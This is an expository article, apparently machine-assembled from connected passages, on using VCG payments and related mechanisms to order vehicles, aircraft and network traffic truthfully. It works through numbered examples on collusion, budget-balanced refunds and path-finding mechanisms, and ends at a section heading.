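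Holding a separate Vickrey auction for each place in the queue can reward misreporting, because the winner delays everyone behind it but pays only the runner-up's bid. Suppose C's delay cost is 3 dollars instead of 1. If B is honest, it loses the first auction to A, waits a minute at a cost of 4 dollars, and then pays 3 dollars to go ahead of C, for a total of 7 dollars. If B reports 7 dollars, it wins the first auction for 6 dollars and comes out 1 dollar ahead. Liao (2021), in *Modular autonomous intersection management simulation for stochastic and priority auction paradigms*, compared three payment rules at a simulated automated intersection. Charging the winner for the delay it caused encouraged truthful reports more than charging it the highest or second-highest bid.

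### Paying for a faster road

At the bottleneck, the operator can change only the order of vehicles. On a road that slows down as it fills, the operator must also decide how many vehicles to let on. Heller and colleagues apply VCG to this case. Drivers report their value of time, and the operator admits each one to the road or keeps them off it.

For example, three drivers lose 6, 5 and 4 dollars per minute of delay, and each can take either the road or a slower route that never gets congested. The road saves 10 minutes for one driver, 7 minutes each for two, and 3 minutes each for three. The best assignment puts the 6-dollar and 5-dollar drivers on the road, which saves 11 × 7 = 77 dollars. Putting one driver on the road would save at most 60 dollars, and putting all three on it would save 45.

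Without the 6-dollar driver, the other two would share the road and save 9 × 7 = 63 dollars. With that driver there, only the 5-dollar driver saves anything, 35 dollars. The 6-dollar driver therefore pays the difference of 28 dollars, which is what the displaced 4-dollar driver would have saved. Heller and colleagues call this part of the payment the reallocation effect. The rest is the congestion effect, the change in travel time for drivers who use the road either way. If the 4-dollar driver had stayed at home, the 6-dollar driver would have displaced nobody but still paid 15 dollars for slowing the 5-dollar driver by three minutes.

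A driver in a great hurry can pay to have the road cleared. If the driver who loses 6 dollars a minute lost 20 instead, the best assignment would give that driver the whole road, and the driver would pay 63 dollars. That is 35 dollars more than before for a trip that is three minutes faster. The faster trip is worth the extra payment if the driver loses more than about 11.67 dollars a minute, and the best assignment clears the road in exactly those cases.

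The operator doesn't need to know beforehand how delay costs vary among drivers, because it calculates the payments from their reports. Heller and colleagues concede that collecting such reports might once have seemed impractical, but they expect that self-driving cars could send them automatically.

### Aircraft in a landing corridor

*Paying for Space* (Chakrabarti and Dixit, 2026) applies VCG payments to automated aircraft that share a landing corridor. Each aircraft has an assigned landing time and reports how much weight it gives to being away from its goal and to using its controls. A central planner divides the airspace so that no two aircraft can collide, and each aircraft then plans its own path within its share.

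In 70 simulated runs with three aircraft, one chosen at random multiplied its reported costs by 100. This lie increased the aircraft's utility on average when there were no payments, but with payments it reduced average utility by about eleven times as much. The lie still increased its utility in some runs with payments because the planner could only approximate the best assignment, so Chakrabarti and Dixit call their mechanism incentive-aware rather than strategyproof.

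The test also covers only one very large lie. A hundredfold exaggeration causes a lot of delay and so brings a large charge, but an aircraft that adds 20 percent to its reported costs might do better, and the averages don't rule that out.

### Agents with budgets, deadlines and rivals

The proof subtracts the payment from the agent's utility dollar for dollar, which assumes that a dollar matters equally to the agent however much it has already paid. This assumption fails when an agent has a limited budget. If A has only 3 dollars to spend, it can't afford the first place, which costs 5, so it does better to report 3, go second and pay 1. The order becomes B, A, C, and the total cost rises from 6 to 8 dollars.

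This is unlikely to matter much when payments are small. At Rey and colleagues' intersection, a driver could cross a hundred times for less than a dollar. The proof still holds when drivers differ in wealth, because a rich driver who would pay a lot to avoid a short wait can report that truthfully. One may still object to the result, and credit schemes try to address that objection.

The operator must also ask a question that the agent can answer truthfully. The Los Angeles toll data suggested that many drivers lose a fixed amount by being late at all, which they can't express as a delay cost per minute. Suppose a vehicle in a three-vehicle queue loses 6 dollars if it waits, however long the wait is. If the others report 5 and 0.50, the first place costs 5.50, so the vehicle wants it and has to report more than 5 to get it. If the others both report 4, the first place costs 8, so the vehicle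 would rather be last and has to report less than 4. No single number is right in both cases, so the vehicle has to guess what the others will report. The operator can fix this by asking how much the vehicle would lose in each place in the queue, here 0, 6 and 6 dollars. The proof then applies, but drivers have more to work out and report.

A harder problem arises when agents care about what happens to others, because strategyproofness guarantees only that an agent can't gain by lying, not that it loses anything by lying. B can report anything between 1 and 6 dollars without changing its own place or payment. But A pays the sum of B's and C's reports, so B can set A's payment anywhere between 2 and 7 dollars.

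An airline could use this to hurt a competitor. If B reports 5.90, A pays 6.90 instead of 5, and B pays nothing extra. This is risky for B, because it has to know roughly what A will report. If A reports only 4.50, B ends up in front and pays 5.50, whereas its delay cost and payment would have totaled 5 if it had reported honestly.

If B cares how long A waits, the operator could in principle let B report that too, since v(x) in the proof can depend on the whole assignment. But if B enjoys A's delay, the operator would then count that enjoyment as a social benefit. Letting B report more doesn't help if B cares about how much A pays rather than how long A waits, because the proof assumes that agents care about no one's payments but their own.

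### Collusion

B can also change its report to lower A's payment. If B reports 1.50 instead of 4, the order stays the same and B still pays 1 dollar, but A's payment falls from 5 dollars to 2.50. If A gives B part of the 2.50 saved, both gain. Archer notes that coalitions can sometimes gain by coordinated lying even though no agent can gain by lying alone.

In this case, only the operator loses, because the vehicles still go in the best order. The same is true if all three vehicles collude and report one hundredth of their delay costs. The operator then collects 6 cents instead of 6 dollars. An operator that wants to reduce delay, not raise money, may not mind.

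Collusion can backfire if the colluders misjudge another agent's delay cost. If C loses 2 dollars a minute instead of 1, B's report of 1.50 puts B last. B then loses 8 dollars, whereas with a truthful report it would have lost 4 dollars in time and paid 2. The total cost of waiting also rises from 8 dollars to 10. Strangers who meet once at a junction would find it hard to arrange such a deal, and B would have to trust A to pay afterwards. Airlines that share an airport every day could arrange one more easily.

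Collusion can do more harm when two agents together can block a third. For example, suppose a gate with two lanes opens every few minutes. A wide truck needs both lanes and would lose 10 dollars by waiting for the next opening. Two cars need one lane each and would lose 3 dollars each by waiting. If everyone reports honestly, the truck goes first, because its loss of 10 dollars is more than the cars' combined loss of 6.

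Now suppose both cars report 11 dollars. The cars go, because their total of 22 is more than the truck's 10. To find the first car's payment, the operator compares what the others lose with and without it. Without the first car, the operator would still let the second car through, since 11 is more than 10. The truck loses 10 dollars either way, so the first car pays nothing. The second car pays nothing for the same reason. Together the cars save 6 dollars, while the truck loses 10.

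Each car pays nothing because the other car's report is enough to hold the truck back. If only one car lies, reporting 11 while the other honestly reports 3, the cars still go, but the liar pays 7 dollars to avoid a delay that would have cost it 3 dollars.

### False identities and fleets

The owner of a single car can play the same trick by inventing a second one. Suppose the only car at the gate would lose 6 dollars by waiting, and would have to pay 10 to beat the truck. If its owner also registers a car that doesn't exist and reports 11 dollars for each, the real car gets through without paying, while the other lane stays empty and the truck waits.

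False identities help only in cases like the gate, where an agent can benefit from making another of its identities look urgent. They don't help in the single-lane queue, because an invented vehicle behind a real one can only increase what the real one pays, and an invented vehicle in front makes the real one wait.

An operator can protect itself by tying each report to a number plate or transponder and fining vehicles that don't turn up. That works better for roads than for online auctions, where a bidder may need only a new e-mail address to pose as a second bidder. It doesn't deal with fleets, whose vehicles are real but have the same owner. A company that owns both cars at the gate can report 11 dollars for each without anyone else's agreement.

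The natural solution is to treat the whole fleet as one agent and charge it for the delay it causes everyone else. The proof then applies to the company, so it has no reason to misreport the delay cost of any of its vehicles. At the gate, a company with two cars would have to pay 10 dollars to save 6, so it would let the truck go first.

But the operator has to know who owns what, and companies won't always want to reveal it. A company gains by hiding that it owns both cars at the gate, but gains by revealing it at the bottleneck. If one company owns A and B at the bottleneck and the operator treats them as separate agents, honest reports cost the company 5 + 1 = 6 dollars. It can reduce this to just over 3 dollars by reporting slightly more than 1 dollar for B. If the operator treats them as one agent, the company pays only 2 dollars, for the two minutes that it delays C, because the company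 itself bears the delay A causes B.

Two unrelated agents might therefore pretend to be one company. At the bottleneck, this would cost the operator 4 dollars but leave the order unchanged. It is a bigger problem at the gate, where it changes who gets through.

### When the owners of links report

The agents so far have been travelers, but agents can also own the links of a network, with an operator paying them to carry its traffic. Each owner knows its own cost of carrying the traffic, and the operator wants the cheapest path. If the operator pays owners what they report, they have the same reason as the Prague taxi drivers to ask for more than their costs.

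Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen applied VCG to this problem. The operator picks the cheapest path according to the reports and pays nothing to owners whose links are not on it. Each owner on the path receives

cost of the cheapest path without the link − cost of the cheapest path if the link were free.

An owner's reported cost appears in neither term of the formula, so the owner can change the payment only by moving the traffic on or off the link. The payment equals the highest cost the owner could have reported without losing the traffic. If a link has no alternative, the formula gives no finite payment, and the link's owner could demand any price from the operator.

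Getting truthful reports can be expensive. Suppose the cheapest path has three links that cost 1 dollar each, and the only rival path costs 9 dollars. Without any one of the three links, the operator would have to use the rival path. The other two links cost 2 dollars together, so the operator pays each link's owner the difference of 7 dollars. The total is 21 dollars, which is seven times what the path costs its owners and more than twice the cost of the rival path.

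The reason is that using the cheap path saves 6 dollars, and the saving depends on all three links. Each owner receives its cost of 1 dollar plus the whole saving of 6, so the operator hands over the same saving three times. In general, if a path costs L, its best rival that shares no links with it costs R, and k different owners hold one link each, the operator pays

L + k × (R − L).

If one company owned all three links and reported as a single agent, the operator would pay it 9 dollars. If the same 3-dollar path had ten owners, the operator would pay 63. The three owners can also raise the total payment by colluding. An owner that reports zero instead of 1 raises each of the other two payments by 1 dollar at no cost to itself, and if all three do so, the operator pays 27.

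Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, apply the idea to the internet, which consists of thousands of separately owned networks. Each network reports what it costs to carry a packet that neither starts nor ends there. They prove that only one strategyproof payment rule, a VCG rule, always uses the cheapest routes and pays nothing to networks that carry no such traffic. So an operator can't avoid overpaying with a cleverer formula unless it gives up one of these requirements. Archer's results also show that, in some natural cases, high payments are inherent in truthful mechanisms and not peculiar to VCG.

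How much an operator overpays depends on how good the alternatives are. In one of Feigenbaum and colleagues' examples, a network that carries a packet at a cost of 1 receives 9, because the next-best route costs 9. They then took a map of 5,773 real networks and assumed that each had a cost of 1 per packet. The average payment was 1.44 and the highest was 9, but 64 percent of payments were exactly 1, with no overpayment. The internet has so many routes that losing one network usually makes little difference. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect similar results with unequal costs.

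They also suggest that very high payments wouldn't last, because they would encourage other networks to build competing links. That is more plausible for cables than for roads, where a rival route may need a new bridge or tunnel.

Unlike the bottleneck, the internet has no central operator, so in their scheme the networks calculate the payments themselves through the messages they already exchange about routes. A network could report its cost honestly and then cheat in the calculation. Requiring networks to sign and check each other's messages would make such cheating detectable, but it would require security infrastructure that the existing protocol lacked.

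## Where the payments go: balanced budgets and voluntary participation

At the bottleneck, VCG collects 5, 1 and 0 dollars from vehicles A, B and C. If the operator spends the money on something the vehicles don't value, they are worse off as a group than in a random order. Economists call this *money burning*, and *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) notes that VCG has been heavily criticized for it.

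In a single-lane queue, the payments always add up to the total delay cost. For example, a vehicle in third place waits two minutes, and each of the two vehicles ahead pays for one of those minutes. Without refunds, the vehicles therefore bear twice the delay cost of the best order, so they do better than under a random order only if the best order cuts delay costs by more than half. For the Prague taxi riders, it cut them by only about 24 percent, so the riders would bear about 2 × 76 = 152 percent of what a random order would cost them.

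Returning the money in equal shares would balance the budget but bring back the incentive to lie. If everyone is honest, each vehicle gets 2 dollars back. If C reports 3.90 instead of 1, it still goes last, but A now pays 7.90 and B pays 3.90. The operator collects 11.80 dollars, and C's share rises to 3.93. B could gain in the same way by overstating its delay cost, since that raises A's payment.

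To keep reports truthful, the operator has to calculate each vehicle's refund without using that vehicle's report. A mechanism is *budget-balanced* if payments and refunds cancel exactly, whatever the vehicles report.

### Why exact balance is usually impossible

Green and Laffont proved that, in general, no mechanism can be strategyproof, balance its budget, and always pick the assignment with the highest social welfare. *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems* (Mitra, 2001) lists related proofs by Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker for public goods and, later, for economies in which people only exchange goods. These requirements conflict because the refunds must add up to the revenue, which depends on everyone's reports, but each person's refund cannot depend on their own report.

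Walker found a test that shows when payments that induce truthful reporting can't balance the budget. It uses the fact that, if the budget does balance, the lowest possible total cost must be a sum of terms that each leave out one agent's report.

1. Pick a low and a high report for each agent.
2. Find the lowest possible total cost for every combination of these reports.
3. Add the costs for combinations with an even number of high reports and subtract the rest.

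If exact balance is possible, the result is zero. A term that leaves out A's report is the same whether A reports low or high, but it has opposite signs in those two combinations, so the two cancel.

Suppose two vehicles at the bottleneck can each report 1 or 4 dollars. The one with the lower report waits a minute, so the total cost is 4 if both report 4, and 1 otherwise. The test gives 1 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is not zero, so exact balance is impossible. The vehicle in front pays an amount set by the other vehicle's report, and there is no third vehicle to receive the money.

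Adding a third agent doesn't always make exact balance possible. At the two-lane gate, a wide truck needs both lanes and two cars need one each. Each can report a loss of 0 or 10 dollars from waiting. The total cost is 10 dollars if the truck and at least one car report 10, and zero otherwise. That happens in three combinations of reports, two with exactly one car reporting 10 and one with both cars reporting 10. The test adds the costs of the first two and subtracts the cost of the third, which gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 rather than zero, so exact balance is impossible here too.

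### A refund that works in a single queue

With three vehicles at the bottleneck, the operator can return everything. It refunds to each vehicle the lower of the other two reports.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payment | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Refund | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Net payment | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

A ends up paying C 4 dollars, which is B's delay cost. Mitra and Mutuswami (2006), in *Group Strategyproofness in Queueing Models*, describe the rule this way. The first in the queue pays the last an amount equal to the middle one's delay cost.

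The operator can return all the VCG payments to the vehicles because the payments can be split by pairs of vehicles. In any pair, the vehicle in front pays the delay cost reported by the one behind, which is the lower of their two reports. Refunding that money to either of them could reward a lie, so it goes to a third vehicle, whose report doesn't affect the amount. The 4 dollars that A pays for delaying B go to C, the 1 dollar that A pays for delaying C goes to B, and the 1 dollar that B pays for delaying C goes to A. This method requires at least three vehicles.

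In a queue of n vehicles, each pair leaves n − 2 others, who share that pair's payment equally. To find one vehicle's refund, rank the other vehicles from the highest delay cost to the lowest and call the k-th highest c(k). This is the lower report in k − 1 of the pairs among them, so

refund = sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of (k − 1)/(n − 2) × c(k).

Suppose vehicle D, with a delay cost of 2 dollars a minute, joins A, B and C. The order becomes A, B, D, C. In that order, the vehicles make VCG payments of 7, 3, 1 and 0 dollars and receive refunds of 2, 2, 3 and 4 dollars, so payments and refunds both total 11 dollars. The net result is that A pays 5 dollars and B pays 1, while D receives 2 and C receives 4.

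Manipushpak Mitra and Arunava Sen showed in 1998 that exact balance is possible in a single queue with a constant delay cost per minute. Suijs (1996), in *On incentive compatibility and budget balancedness in public decision making*, had already found balanced payments for a similar problem in which some jobs take longer than others, as a truck may take longer than a car to pass. The argument from pairs still holds there, because the cost that one vehicle imposes on another depends only on those two vehicles. But Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2023), in *Balanced VCG mechanisms for sequencing problems*, find that the balanced rule fails to treat equals equally when passing times differ. When all vehicles take the same time to pass, the same three economists report in their survey *Recent developments in the queueing problem* (2019), the refund above is the only one that balances the budget and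 always leaves vehicles with equal delay costs equally well off.

With this refund, colluding vehicles take money from other vehicles instead of from the operator. In the four-vehicle queue, B pays half of what D reports, and D receives half of what B reports. If B and D collude by reporting 5.90 and 1.10, the order stays the same, but B pays $0.55 instead of $1, D receives $2.95 instead of $2, and A pays $6.45 instead of $5.

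Mitra and Mutuswami show that with exactly three vehicles, no group can misreport so that every member gains. For any other number, they prove that no efficient, budget-balanced mechanism prevents such joint misreports, provided that payments don't jump while the order stays the same. Even with three vehicles, C could privately pay B to report 5.90, because that would raise the amount C receives from A.

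### Other cost curves and more lanes

The refund above assumes that every minute of waiting costs a vehicle the same. Mitra (2001) concludes in *Mechanism design in queueing problems* that exact balance is possible for a fairly large class of cost curves, which depends on the length of the queue. With three vehicles, the second minute has to cost as much as the first. With four, exact balance is also possible if, for example, the second minute costs each vehicle twice as much as the first and the third costs three times as much.

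Payments cannot balance exactly, however long the queue is, if a vehicle loses a fixed amount by being late at all, as many Los Angeles toll-lane drivers seemed to. If vehicles take different times to pass, exact balance is possible only when each vehicle's cost rises at a constant rate with delay, as Mitra showed in 2002.

Balancing the budget is harder when the bottleneck has several lanes. Suppose the lanes are identical and each passes one vehicle a minute. In *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems*, Mitra proves that exact balance is impossible if the number of lanes is even, or if there are at most twice as many vehicles as lanes. Otherwise, it is possible only for special cost curves.

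With three lanes and ten vehicles, let d1, d2 and d3 be what the first, second and third minutes of waiting cost a vehicle. Exact balance requires

28 × d1 − 56 × d2 + d3 = 0.

Constant delay costs do not satisfy the condition, because 28 − 56 + 1 is not zero. A vehicle that loses 2 dollars in the first minute, 1 in the second and nothing in the third would satisfy it, but there is no reason to expect such a pattern. With an even number of lanes, all the coefficients in the corresponding equation have the same sign, so it holds only if waiting costs nothing.

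The argument from pairs fails here because the delay that one vehicle causes another depends on which other vehicles are in the queue. On a single lane, a vehicle that goes ahead of B always delays B by a minute, but on two lanes it may not delay B at all, because B can use the other lane.

### Whether agents would agree to take part

Whether a mechanism leaves anyone worse off depends on what would happen without it. The table shows what each vehicle loses in time and payments; negative numbers are gains.

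| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| VCG without refunds | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| VCG with the balanced refund | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Existing queue A, C, B | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

A and C do better under the balanced mechanism than in a random order, and B does equally well. In a single queue with constant delay costs, no vehicle ever does worse than in a random order. Chun and colleagues report that under the balanced refund, no vehicle would prefer another's place together with the payment attached to it. Each vehicle therefore does at least as well as its average over all the places and their payments. Those payments sum to zero, so that average is the vehicle's expected delay cost in a random order.

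The payments might attract people who have no trip to make. Someone with nothing to lose by waiting could join the queue of A, B and C, go last and collect 3 dollars. A and B would each pay 50 cents more, and C would receive 2 dollars less. The operator would therefore have to check that vehicles in the queue have a real reason to travel.

The comparison changes if the vehicles are already standing in the order A, C, B. The mechanism saves 3 dollars by letting B go ahead of C, but A would refuse because it would have to pay 4 dollars for a place it already has.

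The operator could leave A where it is and let B and C trade places. The swap would delay C by a minute, which costs C 1 dollar, and save B a minute, which is worth 4 dollars to B, so any price between 1 and 4 dollars would suit both. But B would understate the value of the minute to lower the price, and C would overstate its cost to raise it. To remove both incentives, VCG charges B the 1 dollar that the swap costs C and pays C the 4 dollars that it saves B. The operator has to cover the 3-dollar difference, which equals the swap's entire net saving. It could avoid this subsidy by announcing a fixed price in advance. A price of 2 dollars would work here, but B would refuse to pay 5, and the operator has to set the price without knowing the delay costs.

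Gershkov and Schweinzer's *When queueing is better than push and shove* shows that the problem is general. In their model, each agent knows its own delay cost and the probabilities of everyone else's. Truthful reporting has to be best only on average, which is easier to achieve than strategyproofness. A voluntary mechanism with a balanced budget can always put the queue in the best order if the alternative is a random order, but it never can if the alternative is a first-come, first-served queue, whatever the probabilities.

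They attribute the difference to property rights. An agent at the front of an existing queue owns the first place and knows that it can only be a seller, so it holds out for a higher price. In a random order, each agent has only a chance of each place and could end up as a buyer or a seller. Airlines that already hold landing slots are in the same position as the agent at the front.

Gershkov and Schweinzer find that, for some distributions of delay costs, the problem persists even in long queues, although it fades in ordinary markets with many buyers and sellers. The owner of the first place loses more by swapping with someone at the back than with someone in second place, and so asks a higher price for the first swap. The best order depends only on delay costs, so prices that also depend on the buyer's position make that order harder to reach.

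The operator could weaken these property rights. If it announces that even one refusal will lead to a lottery between the existing queue and a random order, it can achieve the best order, provided the random order is likely enough. Participation is then voluntary only in a weak sense, since the agent at the front agrees only because it might otherwise lose its place. An operator willing to subsidize the trades would not need this threat. Gershkov and Schweinzer describe avoiding outside payments as the hard constraint, whereas allowing a surplus is easy.

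### Partial refunds and other compromises

Where exact balance is impossible, the operator can return part of the money. In 2006, Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a refund that works with any VCG mechanism. As Guo (2026) describes it in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, each of the n agents receives 1/n of the smallest total VCG payment possible given the other agents' reports. No refund can exceed 1/n of what the operator collects, so the operator never runs a deficit.

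In a single queue of n vehicles, Cavallo's refund is the exact refund multiplied by (n − 2)/n. It returns only 2 of the 6 dollars at the three-vehicle bottleneck, but 80 percent of the money with ten vehicles and 98 percent with a hundred. It also returns nearly all the money when many bidders compete for a single item. For auctions of several identical items, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, as well as Hervé Moulin, later derived refunds with the best possible worst-case guarantee for a given number of bidders.

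Other decisions are harder, such as whether a group should build a bridge that everyone can use. Until recently, the best general guarantee for a large group was about half of the welfare its members could have had if everyone were honest and no money were lost. With Guo's new refund, the guaranteed share approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The refund estimates the report it has to ignore by drawing from the other reports, then estimates the error in that estimate, and so on.

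However, Guo proves only that the lost share shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log log n. The value of log log n is about 1.5 for a hundred agents and 2.6 for a million, so the guarantee improves very slowly. The refund also doesn't ensure that every agent is willing to take part.

The operator can instead balance the budget exactly and accept a worse assignment. It picks one agent, ignores that agent's report, runs VCG among the others and gives the money to the ignored agent. Suppose the truck at the gate would lose 10 dollars by waiting and the two cars would lose 6 each. The cars should go first. If the operator ignores one car, the truck goes first and pays the ignored car 6 dollars, and the total loss is 12 dollars instead of 10.

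Nath and Sandholm call the ignored agent a *sink*. They prove that if agents can value outcomes in any way within fixed limits, every deterministic, strategyproof, budget-balanced mechanism that favours no outcome in advance needs at least one sink. With n agents, the smallest achievable worst-case loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ignoring one report matters little in a large group. In their experiments with real data, a simple randomized mechanism's loss was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

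Another option is to require less than strategyproofness. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, showed in 1979 that a mechanism can balance its budget exactly and choose the best assignment if truthful reporting only has to be best on average. Agents and the operator must then agree on how likely each delay cost is. Gershkov and Schweinzer give an example for queues of more than two agents, in which agents bid for each place and the others split the winner's payment equally. In equilibrium this produces the best order, but agents have to work out how much to bid.

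*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) proposes keeping agents uncertain about which of several payment rules will apply. Every rule balances the budget exactly, and each agent's worst case is its VCG payment. An agent that judges its options by the worst case therefore reports truthfully, as it would under VCG. But an airline that had watched the operator choose rules for a year would probably judge its options by how often each rule was used, and might then find a profitable misreport.

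## Truthful mechanisms when the best routes cannot be computed

The VCG proof works only if the operator picks the best assignment. At a single-lane bottleneck, the operator can find it by sorting the reports. On a road network or in open airspace, each vehicle also needs a route, and each route chosen limits the options left for the others. With 20 vehicles and 10 possible routes each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and allowing vehicles to wait adds more.

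Computer scientists call this problem *multi-agent path finding*. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which vehicles move on a graph, a set of points joined by links. In each time step, a vehicle moves to a neighbouring point or waits. Two vehicles collide if they occupy the same point at the same time or swap places along a link. The operator looks for a collision-free path for every vehicle from its start to its goal, usually with the lowest total travel time. The problem arises in routing warehouse robots, trains and aircraft on the ground.

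Finding the best set of paths is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Friedrich and colleagues cite a projection that parcel deliveries alone could put tens of thousands of drones over a city at once. An operator at that scale has to use approximate methods, and VCG payments can then reward lying.

### VCG payments on top of a shortcut

Suppose the operator ranks vehicles at the bottleneck only by reported delay cost per minute, which is the right rule when they all take equally long to pass. A truck loses 5 dollars a minute and blocks the bottleneck for 10 minutes, while a car loses 4 dollars a minute and blocks it for one. The truck goes first, the car waits 10 minutes, and the truck pays the 40 dollars that this wait costs the car.

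If the truck reports 3 dollars, the car goes first. The truck then waits one minute, which costs it 5 dollars, but it pays nothing because it delays nobody, so the lie saves it 35 dollars.

The lie also reduces the total delay cost from 40 dollars to 5. This is expected because VCG payments tie an agent's utility to total welfare. As Nisan and Ronen point out in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011), an agent therefore gains from a lie only if the lie corrects a mistake by the algorithm.

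The operator can't count on such lies to correct the algorithm's mistakes. To correct a mistake, a truck has to know how the algorithm works and roughly what the others will report, and the others may be lying too. Nisan and Ronen illustrate the danger with an auction that gives an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. But Alice and Bob each want to bid less than the other to come second, so Carol may end up with the item although she values it least.

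Path finding has no fix as simple as the one for the truck example, where the operator could divide each delay cost by the passing time. The car would then score 4 and the truck 0.5, so the car would go first.

The operator can also keep the faulty ranking and change the payments. The truck must report more than 4 dollars to go first, and going first saves it one minute, so the operator could charge it 4 × 1 = 4 dollars. That is less than the 5 dollars the truck would lose by waiting, so it reports honestly. The car would have to pay 5 × 10 = 50 dollars to go first but would save only 40, so it reports honestly too. This approach, which builds on Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions, requires that a higher report never increase an agent's delay. It makes the reports truthful but does not improve the assignment, which still costs 40 dollars.

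### Choosing the best from a fixed list

The operator can keep VCG payments without finding the best assignment overall. Before it sees any reports, it fixes a list of possible assignments, called the *range*. It then always picks the assignment on the list with the highest reported welfare. Such a rule is called *maximal-in-range*.

VCG payments make such a rule strategyproof, because the usual proof still works when the list replaces the full set of assignments. Each agent's payment compares the chosen assignment with the one on the list that is best for the others. With these payments, an honest report gets the agent the listed assignment that suits it best. The agent can't change the list, so lying can only lead to another listed assignment, which is no better.

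For example, suppose vehicles A, B and C at the bottleneck lose 6, 4 and 1 dollars a minute, and the operator's list contains only the orders B, A, C and A, C, B. The first order costs 8 dollars in total and the second costs 9, so the operator picks the first, although the best order, A, B, C, would cost 6.

| | Delay cost + payment in B, A, C | Delay cost + payment in A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
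| B | 0 + 7 = 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| C | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

B pays 7 dollars because the others lose 8 dollars in the chosen order and would lose only 1 in the alternative. A and C pay nothing because, for each of them, the chosen order is the better one for the other two. If A or C lied to get the alternative, that vehicle would save time but pay more than the time is worth to it. No vehicle can get the order A, B, C by lying, since that order isn't on the list.

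The truck could gain by lying because the ranking rule could produce either order but didn't always pick the better one. If both orders are on a fixed list, the operator compares 40 dollars with 5 and sends the car first.

The assignments on a fixed list may all be bad. If C were the only vehicle that lost anything by waiting, the best order would put C first, and no vehicle would lose anything. Neither order on the list puts C first, so the loss grows without limit as C's delay cost rises.

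Nisan and Ronen prove that this weakness is hard to avoid. They show that in combinatorial auctions, where agents bid for sets of items, only maximal-in-range algorithms remain truthful when combined with VCG payments, apart from cases with ties. Unless such an algorithm is optimal, it sometimes fails to give an item to the only agent that wants it. They also study a class of cost problems that includes finding the cheapest path through privately owned links, and show that any truthful VCG-based mechanism for these problems that is not optimal is, in some cases, arbitrarily far from optimal. Neither theorem directly covers agents who report only a trip value and a cost per time step, as vehicles do in Friedrich and colleagues' model.

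*Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) points out that a longer list gives a better result but takes more computing. The operator has to draw up the list without knowing what agents value. In the simplest case, the operator sells everything as one lot to whoever values it most. With n bidders, this always achieves at least 1/n of the best possible welfare. *VC v. VCG* (2009) shows that, for combinatorial auctions, no VCG-based mechanism that runs in reasonable time can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the optimum.

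Nisan and Ronen also propose a way to keep using a good but imperfect algorithm. Each agent submits its report together with an *appeal*, a procedure that suggests other inputs for the algorithm to try. The operator runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the suggested inputs, then keeps the result with the highest welfare according to the original reports. The truck could honestly report 5 dollars and suggest that the algorithm try 3. The operator would adopt the suggestion because it cuts the total cost from 40 dollars to 5. An agent that knows of a profitable lie can suggest it openly, and the operator will use it only if it helps. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because it relies on agents having no lie that would serve them better than an appeal. Agents also have to work out what to suggest.

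### Three mechanisms for path finding

Friedrich and colleagues apply VCG payments and fixed lists to path finding where agents report a trip value and a cost per time step. They propose three mechanisms, each of which considers fewer assignments than the one before.

**Optimal search with VCG payments.** The first mechanism uses *conflict-based search*, a standard algorithm that finds the best set of paths.

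1. Give every agent its shortest path, ignoring the others.
2. Find a collision, for example between agents 1 and 2 at some point at time 5.
3. Create two versions of the plan. In one, agent 1 may not be at that point at time 5. In the other, agent 2 may not.
4. In each version, find a new path for the agent with the new restriction.
5. Continue with the most promising version until a plan has no collisions.

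The algorithm explores the most promising plans first, so the first collision-free plan it reaches is the best. To calculate payments, the operator removes each agent in turn and repeats the search, so 50 agents require 51 searches. The searches can run in parallel, but the time for even one can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

**Exhaustive search over priorities.** The second mechanism also starts from shortest paths and looks for collisions. When two agents collide, it creates one version of the plan in which the first agent has priority and another in which the second does. The agent without priority must find a path around the other. If a version contains further collisions, the mechanism splits it again in the same way.

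The usual form of this algorithm is faster because it follows whichever branch has the higher reported welfare and stops at the first collision-free plan. But then the reports determine which plans the algorithm examines, so an agent could lie to steer the search. Friedrich and colleagues instead search every branch and choose the best collision-free plan. The branches depend on starts, goals and a fixed numbering of the agents, so an agent cannot change the list of plans by misreporting its costs. The list can be very long, since 20 successive collisions can produce over a million plans.

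No standard approximate algorithm appears to be maximal-in-range without modification. The usual ones search using estimates that agents can influence through their reported costs.

**The best of m random orders.** The third mechanism gives up searching for collisions.

1. Draw m priority orders of all the agents at random, without using their reports.
2. For each order, give the first agent its shortest path, give the second the shortest path that avoids the first, and so on.
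3. Add up the agents' reported welfare in each of the m plans and choose the plan with the highest total.
4. Charge VCG payments based on these m plans.

With 1,000 agents and 100 orders, this takes 100,000 single-path searches, and many computers can share the work because the orders are independent. The mechanism stays strategyproof even if agents find out which orders the operator drew, because the proof holds for any fixed list. The operator can also use public knowledge when it draws up the list, for example by favouring orders that put known ambulances near the front.

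Some orders could leave an agent with no path if another agent blocked its way. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents wait in private garages before they start and disappear when they reach their goals.

### A cheaper way to calculate payments

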